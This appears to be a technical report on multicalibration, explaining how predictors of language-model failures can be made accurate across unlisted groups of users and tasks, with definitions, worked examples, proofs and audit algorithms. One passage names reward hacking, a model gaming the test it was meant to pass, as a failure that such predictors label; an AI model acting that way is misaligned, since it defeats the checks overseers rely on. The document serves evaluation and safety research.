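# Guaranteeing AI behaviour across groups of users, contexts and tasks that nobody listed in advance

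## Why averages hide failures, and three ways a group can be unanticipated

Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities, such as a lender's or a hospital's, to be accurate for the population as a whole and for every subpopulation that a chosen kind of computation can pick out, whether or not anyone thought to name it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a standard of algorithmic fairness. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, whose users and requests vary far more than loan applicants do. Developers test such a model on the cases they can think of and on samples of past traffic, then release it to people who bring other cases, and the question is how much anyone can promise about its behaviour on those.

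An overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate in a small group of conversations. Suppose 1% of an assistant's conversations concern doses of medicine, and the assistant fails in 60% of them. Those failures add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. If the assistant fails in 1% of its other conversations, the overall rate is about 1.6%, and a developer who sees only that figure cannot tell this assistant from one that fails 1.6% of the time on every subject. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about six dosage failures, mixed in with about ten failures on unrelated subjects.

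Real failures cluster. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required all sixteen tries to be correct, four on each variant, those models' average fell to 86%. A model with the same 3% chance of error on every try would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The measured figure is higher because the errors are concentrated on particular prompts, and most prompts have none.

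Those prompts are hard to guess from the kind of task. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant drew 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together drew 11 out of 324. A tester who had checked "spatial reasoning" with one of those three would have seen almost no failures. Reliability also varies between broad categories. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met the sixteen-try standard on 97.5% of the mathematical and algorithmic families and on 69.9% of the vision families. None of these percentages describes ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made at least one model fail.

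### Populations, groups and predictors

The *population* is all the cases that a claim is about, such as every conversation an assistant will have next month. A *sample* is the part that somebody has collected and examined. A *group* is a set of cases defined by a yes/no function of the observable data, such as "is the prompt in Portuguese?" or "does the prompt mention a medicine and a number?" Groups may overlap. For example, a dosage question in Portuguese belongs to both of these. The *group class* is the set of all groups that a guarantee covers.

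*Group mass* is the share of the population that falls in a group, and it can be tiny for the groups that matter most. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five such messages. Even if a detector caught every one and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, only about one in twenty flagged messages would belong to the group, so a failure rate measured on the flagged messages would mostly reflect messages from outside the group.

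A *predictor* gives each case a probability that some property holds, for example that a response is safe. It is usually separate from the model that wrote the response. The predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that 90% of the responses it scores at 0.9 are safe. Suppose it scores 1,000 responses at 0.9 and 900 of them are safe, as calibration requires. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 answer dosage questions, and that only 40 of those are safe, compared with 860 of the other 900. The predictor's scores are far too high for the dosage answers and slightly too low for the rest, but the errors cancel in the average. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a perfectly calibrated score can be too low for all questions about US state capitals and too high for all requests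 for academic citations.

Correcting the predictor would replace a misleading 0.9 with an accurate 0.4, but the dosage answers would be no safer until somebody acted on the new score by withholding them, attaching a warning or retraining the model.

### What counts as a failure

"Aligned behaviour" is too vague for any of this arithmetic, so researchers usually replace it with a yes/no property of a prompt and its response, such as whether the response invents a fact, breaks a safety rule or games the test it was supposed to pass. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, set up the problem this way for hallucinations, safety violations and reward hacking. People or other models label a sample of these pairs, and the later analysis assumes the labels are correct. Detommaso and colleagues explicitly take no position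 on what makes a response good and assume that somebody has supplied a labelled dataset.

The labels are only moderately reliable. Clinicians who rated responses to people in mental distress for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three human annotators disagreed about whether the user's intent fell under non-violent crime in 301 of every 1,000 conversations. Three frontier models given the same written definition disagreed in 84. The models' labels are therefore more reproducible, but models with similar training can share a mistake. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people checked each item against a stated rule. Their individual judgements matched the benchmark's model-made labels 81.6% of the time overall, and about 73% of the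 time on responses written to be borderline.

Label errors do the most damage when they vary from group to group. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same responses. The judges agreed fairly closely on whether responses to violent or criminal requests were safe. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the others by calling most of the responses unsafe, and its verdicts on those responses matched across six languages only 80% of the time. These models are now small or older ones, and a current judge may well do better. But if a judge has a consistent slant, a predictor trained on its labels could still pass every calibration test on financial questions while reproducing the judge's opinion of financial advice. Every guarantee is therefore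 relative to the labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state this limit themselves, since they address errors that a learning algorithm introduces and leave aside bias already in the data.

### Unnamed, outside the class, unsampled

A group can escape its developers' attention in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A group may be merely *unnamed*, meaning that nobody wrote it down but it belongs to the class that a method searched. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention, as one example of a class, every combination of four yes/no attributes. If a developer records 50 attributes of each prompt, there are 230,300 ways to choose four of them. Each attribute can be present or absent, which makes nearly 3.7 million groups. No team would list those by hand, but a guarantee for the class covers them all. This is the main reason to take multicalibration seriously as a tool against surprises.

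Other groups lie *outside the class*. Fedorova and colleagues found a clear case in a predictor of whether a small open model, Qwen3-8B, had answered correctly. They had already corrected the predictor topic by topic. On computer-security questions where it gave 70% to 80% confidence, its mean confidence of 76.1% was close to the actual accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% of the answers were right where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% where it had not. A class made only of topics cannot represent that difference. When the researchers added groups defined by features of the reasoning, the class included the failing set. So whether a group falls outside the class depends on what somebody chose to record and which functions of it they allowed.

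Some sets fall outside any reasonable class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, a year ahead, gives each of ten winter days in a city an 80% chance of rain. It rains on eight of them. The forecast was badly off on the two dry days, but nothing known a year earlier distinguished them from the other eight, so it would be odd to blame the forecaster.

Finally, a group may be *unsampled*, meaning that it is absent from the population that supplied the labelled data, or so rare there that the sample includes almost none of it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI forecasts a new model's failures by having it write fresh replies within past ChatGPT conversations, about 1.3 million of them in this work. Their main forecasts left out enterprise customers, API traffic, temporary chats and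 conversations with attached files. They therefore present the forecasts as estimates for the sampled traffic only, and they note that new tools, world events and the seasons all change what people ask. This drift was modest between successive releases of one product. For GPT-5.4, they estimate that the largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had matched the real one. That is reassuring about overall rates of known kinds of misbehaviour in a familiar product, but it is little evidence about users who never appeared in the logs.

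Testing can miss rare failures even when the population sampled matches the one met in use. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish this problem of scale from *distribution shift*, where the two populations differ. To address the problem of scale, they estimate the probability that each test query draws out the bad behaviour, then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grow as the test gets larger. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse risk fell within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer can use such a forecast to estimate roughly how likely the worst queries are to draw out the behaviour. The forecast does not describe the group those queries belong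 to, and it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

The rest of this report checks each method against these three senses of "unanticipated". Even a strong theorem about unnamed groups does not apply to groups outside the class or groups absent from the data.

### Why no guarantee can cover every group

If the class included every conceivable group, only a perfect detector could be calibrated on all of them. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 responses with a score of 0.9 are unsafe. Those 100 form a group of their own, and on that group the predictor is off by 0.9. The 900 safe responses form another. To be calibrated on both groups, a predictor would have to give 0 to every unsafe response and 1 to every safe one.

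Fedorova and colleagues make the general point that if every single case counts as its own group, the predictor must give every case its exact probability. Nobody can learn those probabilities from a finite sample without further assumptions, because most cases never appear in the sample, and there are too many possible pairs of prompt and response to collect them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call protection for every subpopulation "information-theoretically unattainable" from a small sample. More computing power would not help, because the sample doesn't contain the necessary information.

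A weaker guarantee would cover only groups above some minimum size. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines this option for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true outcome with a stated probability. Its motivating example is a doctor whose ranges are right for 95% of patients on average but for 0% of those under 25. Suppose the doctor wants 95% for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A crude method is to widen the ranges until they are right 99.5% of the time overall. The misses then amount to 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fell within one group of that minimum size, the ranges would still be right for 95% of that group. But the ranges become very wide, and for groups of one hundredth the overall figure would have to be 99.95%. Barber and colleagues proved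 that, without assumptions about the population, no method does essentially better than this, because the misses are always concentrated in some of the possible groups of a given size.

Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees become possible again when the groups must have a limited form, such as sets of patients who resemble one another. They also show that what must be given up in return depends on how complex the permitted class of groups is. A short fixed list is almost trivial to handle. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a fixed number of groups divides the population into a limited number of cells by membership, so one can estimate the average label in each cell. Ten groups give at most 1,024 cells, but fifty can give about 10^15, which is more than anyone has labels for.

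Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose a middle course between checking a short list of groups and checking every possible group, which is impossible. Their standard, multicalibration, requires a predictor to be calibrated simultaneously on every sufficiently large group that some bounded computation, such as a small decision tree, could pick out from the available data. A richer class of computations covers more groups but is harder to search and to learn.

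## Multicalibration: the definition and the algorithm that enforces it

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration to address a problem in lending, which they illustrate with a bank that predicts how likely each applicant is to repay a mortgage. In one disadvantaged community, applicants are on average unlikely to repay. Distinguishing between them would add little to the bank's returns, so an algorithm built to maximise those returns may concentrate on other applicants and give everyone in the community the same low score.

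That score can be perfectly calibrated. Suppose the community has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying and 800 have a 10% chance. About 260 of them will repay, so a score of 0.26 for all 1,000 matches the expected repayment rate. A bank that lends only at 0.7 and above will still turn down all 200 applicants who are likely to repay, yet the score will pass a calibration check on the community as a whole.

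Multicalibration rules out the problem if the class contains a group function that picks out the 200, such as "steady income and no missed payments". Their scores must then be close to 0.9.

A rival standard, called balance, requires that people who go on to repay get the same average score in every group, and likewise people who default. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object that the true probabilities usually violate balance. For example, Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and a genetic test that lowered their risk scores to achieve balance would serve them badly. The researchers concede that someone who wants to correct for past discrimination may want scores that deliberately depart from the true probabilities, which multicalibration does not provide. This limitation matters less when the score estimates how likely a response is to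 be safe, because the developer then wants the true probability.

### The two definitions

Write $x$ for a case and $y$ for its label, which is 1 if the property holds and 0 if not. The predictor's score is $f(x)$. A group function $g(x)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, $G$ is the group class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the whole population. A predictor is *multiaccurate*, up to a tolerance $\tau$, if

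$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(f(x)-y)\big]\,\right| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

The average score in each group roughly equals the share of the group that has the property. This condition is also called "multi-accurate in expectation" or "group-conditional unbiasedness".

*Multicalibration* splits each group further, by score. Let $\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}$ be 1 for the cases that score exactly $v$ and 0 for the rest. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* measures the error as

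$$\max_{g \in G}\ \sum_{v}\ \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}\,(v-y)\big]\,\right|.$$

For any group and score, the predictor's bias is the average of $v-y$ over the cases in that group with that score. Because $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the whole population, each term is this bias multiplied by the share of the population that those cases make up. A group's error is the sum of the absolute values of its terms over all scores, and the formula takes the largest error of any group. If the community in the lending example supplies a tenth of all applicants, its 200 good applicants make up 0.02 of the population. Their score is too low by 0.64, so as a group they have an error of 0.0128.

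Multicalibration takes the absolute value of the bias at each score before summing, so each score's bias counts in full. Multiaccuracy differs only in taking the absolute value after the sum, which lets an overestimate at one score cancel an underestimate at another. Summing over scores also exposes a way of hiding mistakes that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe, in which the mistakes are spread over many slightly different scores, with so few cases at each that no single term looks large.

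Because this measure weights errors by group mass, a group as rare as the 0.05% of OpenAI messages with signs of suicidal thinking can have an error of at most 0.0005, however wrong its scores are. An error of $\varepsilon$ permits an average bias of $\varepsilon/\mu$ inside a group of mass $\mu$, so a certified error of 0.01 guarantees nothing about the average bias in any group below 1% of the population. The original definition, which does not weight by mass, requires that in every group in the class, scores lie within $\alpha$ of the true rates for all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the members. Small groups remain difficult under this definition, because the algorithm needs a minimum group mass, $\gamma$, and gets slower as $\gamma$ shrinks.

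A squared variant of the measure is better suited to proofs. Roth, in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook on uncertainty estimation, squares the bias at each score, averages over the group and multiplies by the group's mass, and requires the result to be at most $\alpha$ for every group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a squared error of $\alpha$ guarantees an absolute error of at most $\sqrt{\alpha}$. Guaranteeing an absolute error of at most 0.01 by this inequality therefore requires a squared error of at most 0.0001.

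### Why multiaccuracy alone is weaker

Four kinds of response, A, B, C and D, are equally common. A and C are always safe, and B and D never are. A predictor scores A and D as 1 and B and C as 0. The class contains two groups, one with all four kinds and one with only A, C and D.

Across all the responses, the average score is one half and half are safe. In the group of A, C and D, the average score is two thirds and two thirds are safe. The predictor is therefore multiaccurate with no error. But half of the responses with a score of 1 are safe, and so are half of those with a score of 0, so the score carries no information about safety. A much cruder rule that calls a response safe if it belongs to the group would be right three times out of four.

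This case is a small example of a theorem by Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*. They measure a rule's accuracy by its correlation with the labels, where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. The crude rule above has a correlation of one half. They prove that even when the class contains a rule this good, a perfectly multiaccurate predictor can be useless, meaning that no reinterpretation of its scores correlates with the labels. A multiaccurate predictor is guaranteed to contain some information only when some rule in the class has a correlation above one half.

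Requiring calibration on the whole population removes this failure. Casacuberta and colleagues show that if a predictor is both multiaccurate and calibrated overall, then checking whether its score exceeds one half predicts the labels about as well as the best rule in the class. They call this combination *calibrated multiaccuracy*. It is only a little harder to achieve than multiaccuracy, and they recommend it as a less demanding substitute for multicalibration in some uses.

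Being calibrated overall and right on average within each group is not a substitute for multicalibration when the purpose is to make a score trustworthy within each group. Suppose a predictor estimates the probability that a response is safe. Half of all responses are medical, and in both the medical and non-medical groups, the predictor scores half of the responses 0.9 and the rest 0.5. Among medical responses, 80% of those scored 0.9 are safe, as are 60% of those scored 0.5. Among the others, the figures are 100% and 40%. The predictor is calibrated overall at both scores, and its average for medical responses is exactly right, at 0.7. But every score it gives to a medical response is off by 0.1, and someone who relies on a 0.9 for medical responses will see twice as many failures as the score implies.

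### Auditing and patching

The algorithm that enforces multicalibration alternates between looking for a set of cases on which the predictions are biased and correcting those predictions. Detommaso and colleagues call it iterative grouped histogram binning. Roth's version works as follows.

1. Round every score to the nearest point on a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.
2. Audit. For each group and each score on the grid, take the labelled cases that have both. Work out their mass, the share of them with label 1, and the gap between that share and the score. Multiply the mass by the square of the gap.
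3. Stop if, for every group, these products add up to no more than the tolerance.
4. Otherwise, patch. Find the group and score with the largest product, and replace the score of exactly those cases by their observed share, rounded to the grid.
5. Go back to step 2.

One pass through the list would be enough if no groups overlapped. But when they do, a patch for one group can break calibration for another, so the audit has to start again after each patch. When the class is too large to list, a learning algorithm has to do the search in step 2, which is computationally hard for many classes.

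Without the rounding, the procedure would be much slower. Each patch could create a score that no case had before, splitting the population into ever smaller subsets, and patching a smaller subset improves the predictions less. Roth notes that the procedure would still finish eventually. Rounding also leaves more labelled cases at each score, which makes the observed shares more reliable.

### A worked example

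Suppose a predictor gives every response from an assistant a score of 0.9, and 90% of the responses are safe. The listed groups are all responses, medical responses, and Spanish responses. Nobody has listed medical responses in Spanish, of which only half are safe. To keep the arithmetic clear, the example skips the rounding and stops once no single product of mass and squared bias exceeds 0.002.

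| Responses | Mass | True rate | Score at start | After patch 1 | After patch 2 | After patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and Spanish | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Medical only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spanish only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The scores start out calibrated across all responses. Medical responses are safe 80% of the time, which gives a product of 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.004. Spanish responses are safe 76.7% of the time, which gives 0.3 × 0.133² = 0.0053. The Spanish product is larger, so the first patch moves the scores of all Spanish responses to 0.767.

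The first patch makes the score for Spanish-only responses less accurate, since 0.9 was correct, but it also gives Spanish responses a score of their own. In the next audit, the medical responses that score 0.767 are therefore exactly the ones in Spanish, although no listed group contains only those. Their product is 0.1 × 0.267² = 0.0071, the largest available, so the second patch moves them to 0.5. The Spanish-only responses are now alone at 0.767, with a true rate of 0.9 and a product of 0.0036, and the third patch returns them to 0.9. The three patches reduce squared error by 0.0053, 0.0071 and 0.0036, or 0.016 in total, and the unlisted overlap now has its correct score.

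The largest remaining product is 0.0018, for everyone at a score of 0.9, so the algorithm halts. Responses at that score are now safe 94.4% of the time, because unsafe ones have moved to other scores. On the absolute measure, the error was 0.04 for the medical and Spanish groups at the start and is 0.04 for everyone at the end, so it has not improved. A developer who cares about the absolute measure has to set a stricter tolerance. At 0.0003, the algorithm would make four more patches and reach the true rate for all four rows.

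Multiaccuracy would have done less for the overlap. Detommaso and colleagues describe a way to get it without any loop, which is to give each group a fixed correction and choose the corrections by linear regression. Here that adds 0.136 for everyone, then subtracts 0.184 from medical responses and 0.208 from Spanish ones. The average score is now exactly right for all three listed groups, but medical responses in Spanish score 0.644 when only half of them are safe. The "neither" responses score 1.036, which is not even a probability. (Logistic regression avoids that second problem.)

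The overlap came out right by luck, though. In a second example, all four rows have mass 0.25 and every response scores 0.7. The true rates are 0.5 for medical responses in Spanish, 0.9 for medical only, 0.9 for Spanish only and 0.5 for neither. Medical responses, Spanish responses and responses overall are then each safe 70% of the time. The predictor is multicalibrated on these three listed groups, so the audit finds nothing to patch, and medical responses in Spanish keep a score that is 0.2 too high. A developer who wants overlaps covered must include them in the class, for instance by using all combinations of two attributes.

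### Why the procedure stops

One patch can undo the work of another, so we need a proof that the loop ends. The proof shows that every patch lowers the predictor's squared error, $\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-y)^2]$.

Consider the set of cases that a patch changes. Let its mass be $\mu$, its current score $v$, and the share of its cases with label 1 be $\bar y$. For each case in the set,

$$(v-y)^2 = (v-\bar y)^2 + 2(v-\bar y)(\bar y-y) + (\bar y-y)^2.$$

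Now average over the set. The middle term disappears, because $\bar y$ is the average of $y$. The last term is the squared error that remains once the score has become $\bar y$. So the patch lowers the average error in the set by $(v-\bar y)^2$. Cases outside the set keep their scores, and the error over the whole population therefore falls by

$$\mu\,(v-\bar y)^2,$$

the patched mass times the squared bias. This is the same product that the audit maximises, so the algorithm always takes the patch that lowers the error most.

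Squared error is always between 0 and 1, so if every patch removes more than some amount $c$, the algorithm makes fewer than $1/c$ patches. It also never returns to an earlier predictor, because each patch lowers the error. In the worked example, the error starts at 0.09, of which 0.07 is due to chance and no score could remove it. With a tolerance of 0.002 per patch, the remaining 0.02 allows fewer than ten patches, and the algorithm used three.

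Roth's bound accounts for rounding and for a tolerance that applies to whole groups. The grid has a spacing of $\alpha$, so there are at most $1/\alpha + 1$ different scores. If a group's products add up to more than $\alpha$, at least one of them must be $\alpha^2/2$ or more. Rounding moves the new score at most $\alpha/2$ away from the observed share, which adds at most $\alpha^2/4$ to the squared error. Each round therefore reduces the squared error by at least $\alpha^2/4$, and the algorithm stops in fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds. This limit is 400 rounds for an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and 40,000 for an $\alpha$ of 0.01.

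This bound does not depend on the number of groups. A class of ten million groups needs no more patches in the worst case than a class of ten, although finding each patch may take far longer.

The idea of passing a whole class of tests by repeated correction is older than multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit the multiaccuracy version to Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, who used it in 2009 to prove a complexity theory result about distributions that small circuits cannot tell apart. Multicalibration is more complicated because the sets to check depend on the predictor's current scores, so they change with every patch.

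### How complicated the corrected predictor has to be

One might suspect that a standard this demanding can be met only by a predictor that has learned the true probability of every case. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved otherwise. Whatever the true probabilities are, there is an $\alpha$-multicalibrated predictor that a circuit of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{s}{\alpha^4\gamma}\right)$$

can compute. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations, and its size is the number of operations. The letter $s$ stands for the size of circuit needed to decide whether a case belongs to a group in the class, $\alpha$ for the permitted calibration error, and $\gamma$ for the smallest group mass in the class. The $O$ means "up to a constant factor".

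The proof consists of writing the algorithm as a circuit. Each patch becomes one instruction: if the case is in this group and its current score is $v$, change the score by a set amount. Each instruction needs one copy of the group's circuit plus a little arithmetic, so the size of the whole circuit is about $s$ times the number of patches.

Suppose the grid spacing is $\alpha$. The algorithm ignores any score assigned to less than a fraction $\alpha^2$ of a group, so each set it patches has mass at least $\alpha^2\gamma$. The bias on each set is at least of order $\alpha$. Each patch reduces the squared error by at least the mass times the squared bias, which is of order $\alpha^4\gamma$. Since the total error is at most 1, the algorithm makes at most about $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ patches.

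The bound in this theorem doesn't depend on how complex the rule behind the true probabilities is, or on how many groups the class contains. The predictor can be much simpler than the truth because it only has to be right on average over the sets that the class can pick out. In the earlier example with four kinds of response, two patches would give A, C and D a score of two thirds and leave B at 0. That predictor is perfectly multicalibrated, even though responses of kind D are never safe, because no group separates D from A and C.

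Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the predictor as "only slightly larger" than the circuits for the groups, which is generous when the tolerance $\alpha$ is small. For an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and groups as small as 1% of the population, $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ is already a million, and halving $\alpha$ multiplies it by sixteen. These are worst-case figures, and real runs may need far fewer patches, but the theorem is better evidence that multicalibration is possible in principle than that it takes little computation.

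### What happens to accuracy

Many fairness requirements make a predictor less accurate, but multicalibration need not, because each patch lowers the squared error. The initial rounding can raise that error slightly, by at most $\alpha + \alpha^2/4$ in Roth's analysis.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a more useful result, which applies to any existing predictor, such as a neural network that is accurate but badly calibrated. Suppose we add groups to the class based on the network's scores, so that one group contains the cases it scores at about 0.1, another those at about 0.2, and so on. Some predictor is then multicalibrated on the enlarged class and has a squared error less than $6\alpha$ above the network's. If its scores differ substantially from the network's, its squared error is lower by at least the average squared difference between the two sets of scores, minus a small allowance.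 The same construction works against a whole collection of rival predictors at once. The allowance is not always negligible, however, since an $\alpha$ of 0.01 permits an increase in squared error of up to 0.06, which would be two thirds of the starting error in the worked example.

These results concern squared error averaged over the population. A patch can still harm particular cases, as the first patch did to the Spanish-only responses, or worsen other measures of quality. The results also assume the true rates are known, but in practice the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of labelled cases. Detommaso and colleagues warn that the procedure tends to overfit, because only a handful of examples in a group may share a given score. A patch can then fit chance patterns in the sample and make the predictor worse on new cases. One of their remedies is to patch all members of a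 group who score at or below some value, which gives larger sets to average over. Under a mild continuity condition, perfect multicalibration on these larger sets is equivalent to perfect multicalibration on the original ones.

Evidence from large-scale use is mostly favourable. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method that runs on hundreds of prediction models at Meta. Its users name the features that matter to them, such as age and country, and do not have to define groups. In each round, the software fits a set of decision trees that take the current score as one of their inputs. It repeats this because correcting the scores for some cases can make others less accurate. Across more than 120 models, the method improved overall calibration error in 86.0%, log loss (a standard penalty for confident mistakes) in 88.7%, and the ranking of positive cases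 above negative ones in 76.7%.

To limit overfitting, Tax and colleagues hold out part of the data and stop when another round would increase the loss on it. If the first round would do so, the software keeps the original predictor. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, that after $T$ rounds of this version the multicalibration error on the training data is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Their experiments on real datasets confirmed that early stopping on held-out data is necessary.

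## Searching a rich class of groups

The number of patches that multicalibration needs does not depend on the size of the class, but the time it takes to find each patch does. The basic algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues checks every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. A computer can check the 3.7 million groups that fix four attributes out of 50. But if a group may fix any number of the 50, each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored, which makes 3^50 groups, or about 7 × 10^23, too many for any computer to check one by one.

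A rich class of groups still has a short description, such as "all combinations of these attributes" or "all decision trees of depth four", and learning algorithms routinely search classes like these. Software that fits a decision tree often finds a good one without listing every possible tree. An audit can use the same software to predict where the scores are wrong.

### Turning the audit into a learning problem

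The audit needs a *weak agnostic learner*. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any rule in the class, and "weak" means that a slight correlation with them is good enough. Let $c(x)$ be 1 for members of a group and −1 for everyone else, and let every case carry a label $z$ between −1 and 1. Whenever some group in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,z] > \rho,$$

the learner must return a function $h$, with values between −1 and 1, such that $\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,z] > \tau$. The threshold $\tau$ may be smaller than $\rho$. In the definition that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use, $h$ may be any function at all, even one that matches no group in the class.

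Their reduction then runs as follows.

1. Choose a score $v$, and shift it if it is wrong on average for all the cases that have it.
2. Label each of those cases with its error, $f(x)-y$. Label every other case 0.
3. Run the learner on these labels, and again with their signs reversed.
4. If the learner returns a function $h$, change the scores from $v$ to $v-\eta h(x)$ for a small step $\eta$, keeping them between 0 and 1. (After a run with reversed signs, add instead of subtracting.)
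5. Repeat until the learner finds nothing at any score.

In the earlier example, 1,000 responses all score 0.9, and 100 of them answer dosage questions, of which only 40 are safe. Each response is labelled with its error, which is 0.9 if the response is unsafe and −0.1 if it is safe. The labels average zero over all 1,000 responses, but they average 0.5 over the dosage answers and about −0.056 over the rest. The dosage group therefore has a correlation of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.056, or 0.1, with the errors. The learner can find this group without anyone suggesting dosage as a topic, as long as the group is in the class and the learner is good enough to detect it.

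The learner might return something cruder, such as a function that is 1 when the prompt contains a number and −1 when it does not. That still helps. Changing the scores by $\eta h$ changes the squared error by

$$-2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)(f(x)-y)] + \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2] \le -2\eta\tau+\eta^2,$$

and with $\eta=\tau$ this is a fall of at least $\tau^2$. So there can be at most $1/\tau^2$ updates, whatever functions the learner returns.

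Small groups place severe demands on the learner. In the formal theorem, the correlation $\rho$ that the learner must respond to can be no larger than $\alpha^2\lambda\gamma/2$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted calibration error, $\lambda$ is the spacing of the score grid and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. If $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1 and every group is at least 1% of the population, the learner has to respond to a correlation of 0.000005.

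### Why no other method avoids the learning problem

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that no algorithm can reach multicalibration without solving a learning problem. They reverse the reduction, using any fast method for producing multicalibrated predictors for a class to build a weak agnostic learner.

The learner is given arbitrary labels between −1 and 1 that correlate with some group in the class, and must find a function that correlates with them. If the labels average well above or below zero, a constant guess is enough. A constant also works if the group is tiny, because the correlation must then come mostly from the cases outside it. Otherwise the labels average about zero overall but are noticeably positive within a sizeable group. In that case, the learner trains a predictor of the labels that is multicalibrated on the class and on the population as a whole. The predictor has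 to give members of that group positive scores on average, so its scores cannot all be near zero. Because it is also calibrated overall, cases with positive scores have positive labels on average, and cases with negative scores have negative ones. The sign of the score therefore correlates with the labels.

The theorem guarantees a weaker correlation than the best group has. For example, if the best group has a correlation of 0.2, the smallest group mass is 0.05 and the calibration error is 0.005, the guaranteed correlation is only 0.03. But because the losses are polynomial, theorists count the two tasks as equally hard.

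The equivalence holds for worst-case true probabilities. A model that has learned the true probability of every case is multicalibrated on every class, so there are no miscalibrated groups to search for.

### Auditing decisions instead of probabilities

At about the same time, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, found the same connection for a different standard. They audit yes/no decisions by checking whether each group's acceptance rate, or its false positive rate, is close to the whole population's. Their measure of unfairness multiplies the gap by the size of the group, as the mass-weighted measure of multicalibration error does.

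In their example, race and gender are independent and evenly split, and a classifier accepts exactly the Black men and the white women. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so an audit that checks race and gender separately finds no disparity, even though the classifier rejects every Black woman. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, describe a version of this problem in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, partly because the judge worried about how many protected classes might follow.

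Kearns and colleagues turn the audit into a learning problem by treating the classifier's decisions as the labels. If a group's acceptance rate is unusual, membership of the group helps to predict who gets accepted. In the example, guessing "accepted" for black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, since it fails only for the white women. Guessing from race alone or gender alone is right 50% of the time. When half of all decisions are acceptances, a group whose mass times gap is $\gamma$ predicts the decisions, directly or in reverse, with an accuracy of at least $1/2+\gamma$. Conversely, any function in the class that beats chance by $\gamma$ yields a group whose unfairness is at least $\gamma/2$. The auditor doesn't need to see inside the classifier or know what other data it uses.

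The definitions differ in that Kearns and colleagues require the learner to return a function from the class itself, because their auditor has to produce a specific group as evidence. Learning theorists call such a learner *proper*.

### Which searches are hard, and on what assumptions

Weak agnostic learning is intractable for many classes, and every such hardness result also applies to audits. The results differ in their assumptions and the algorithms they cover.

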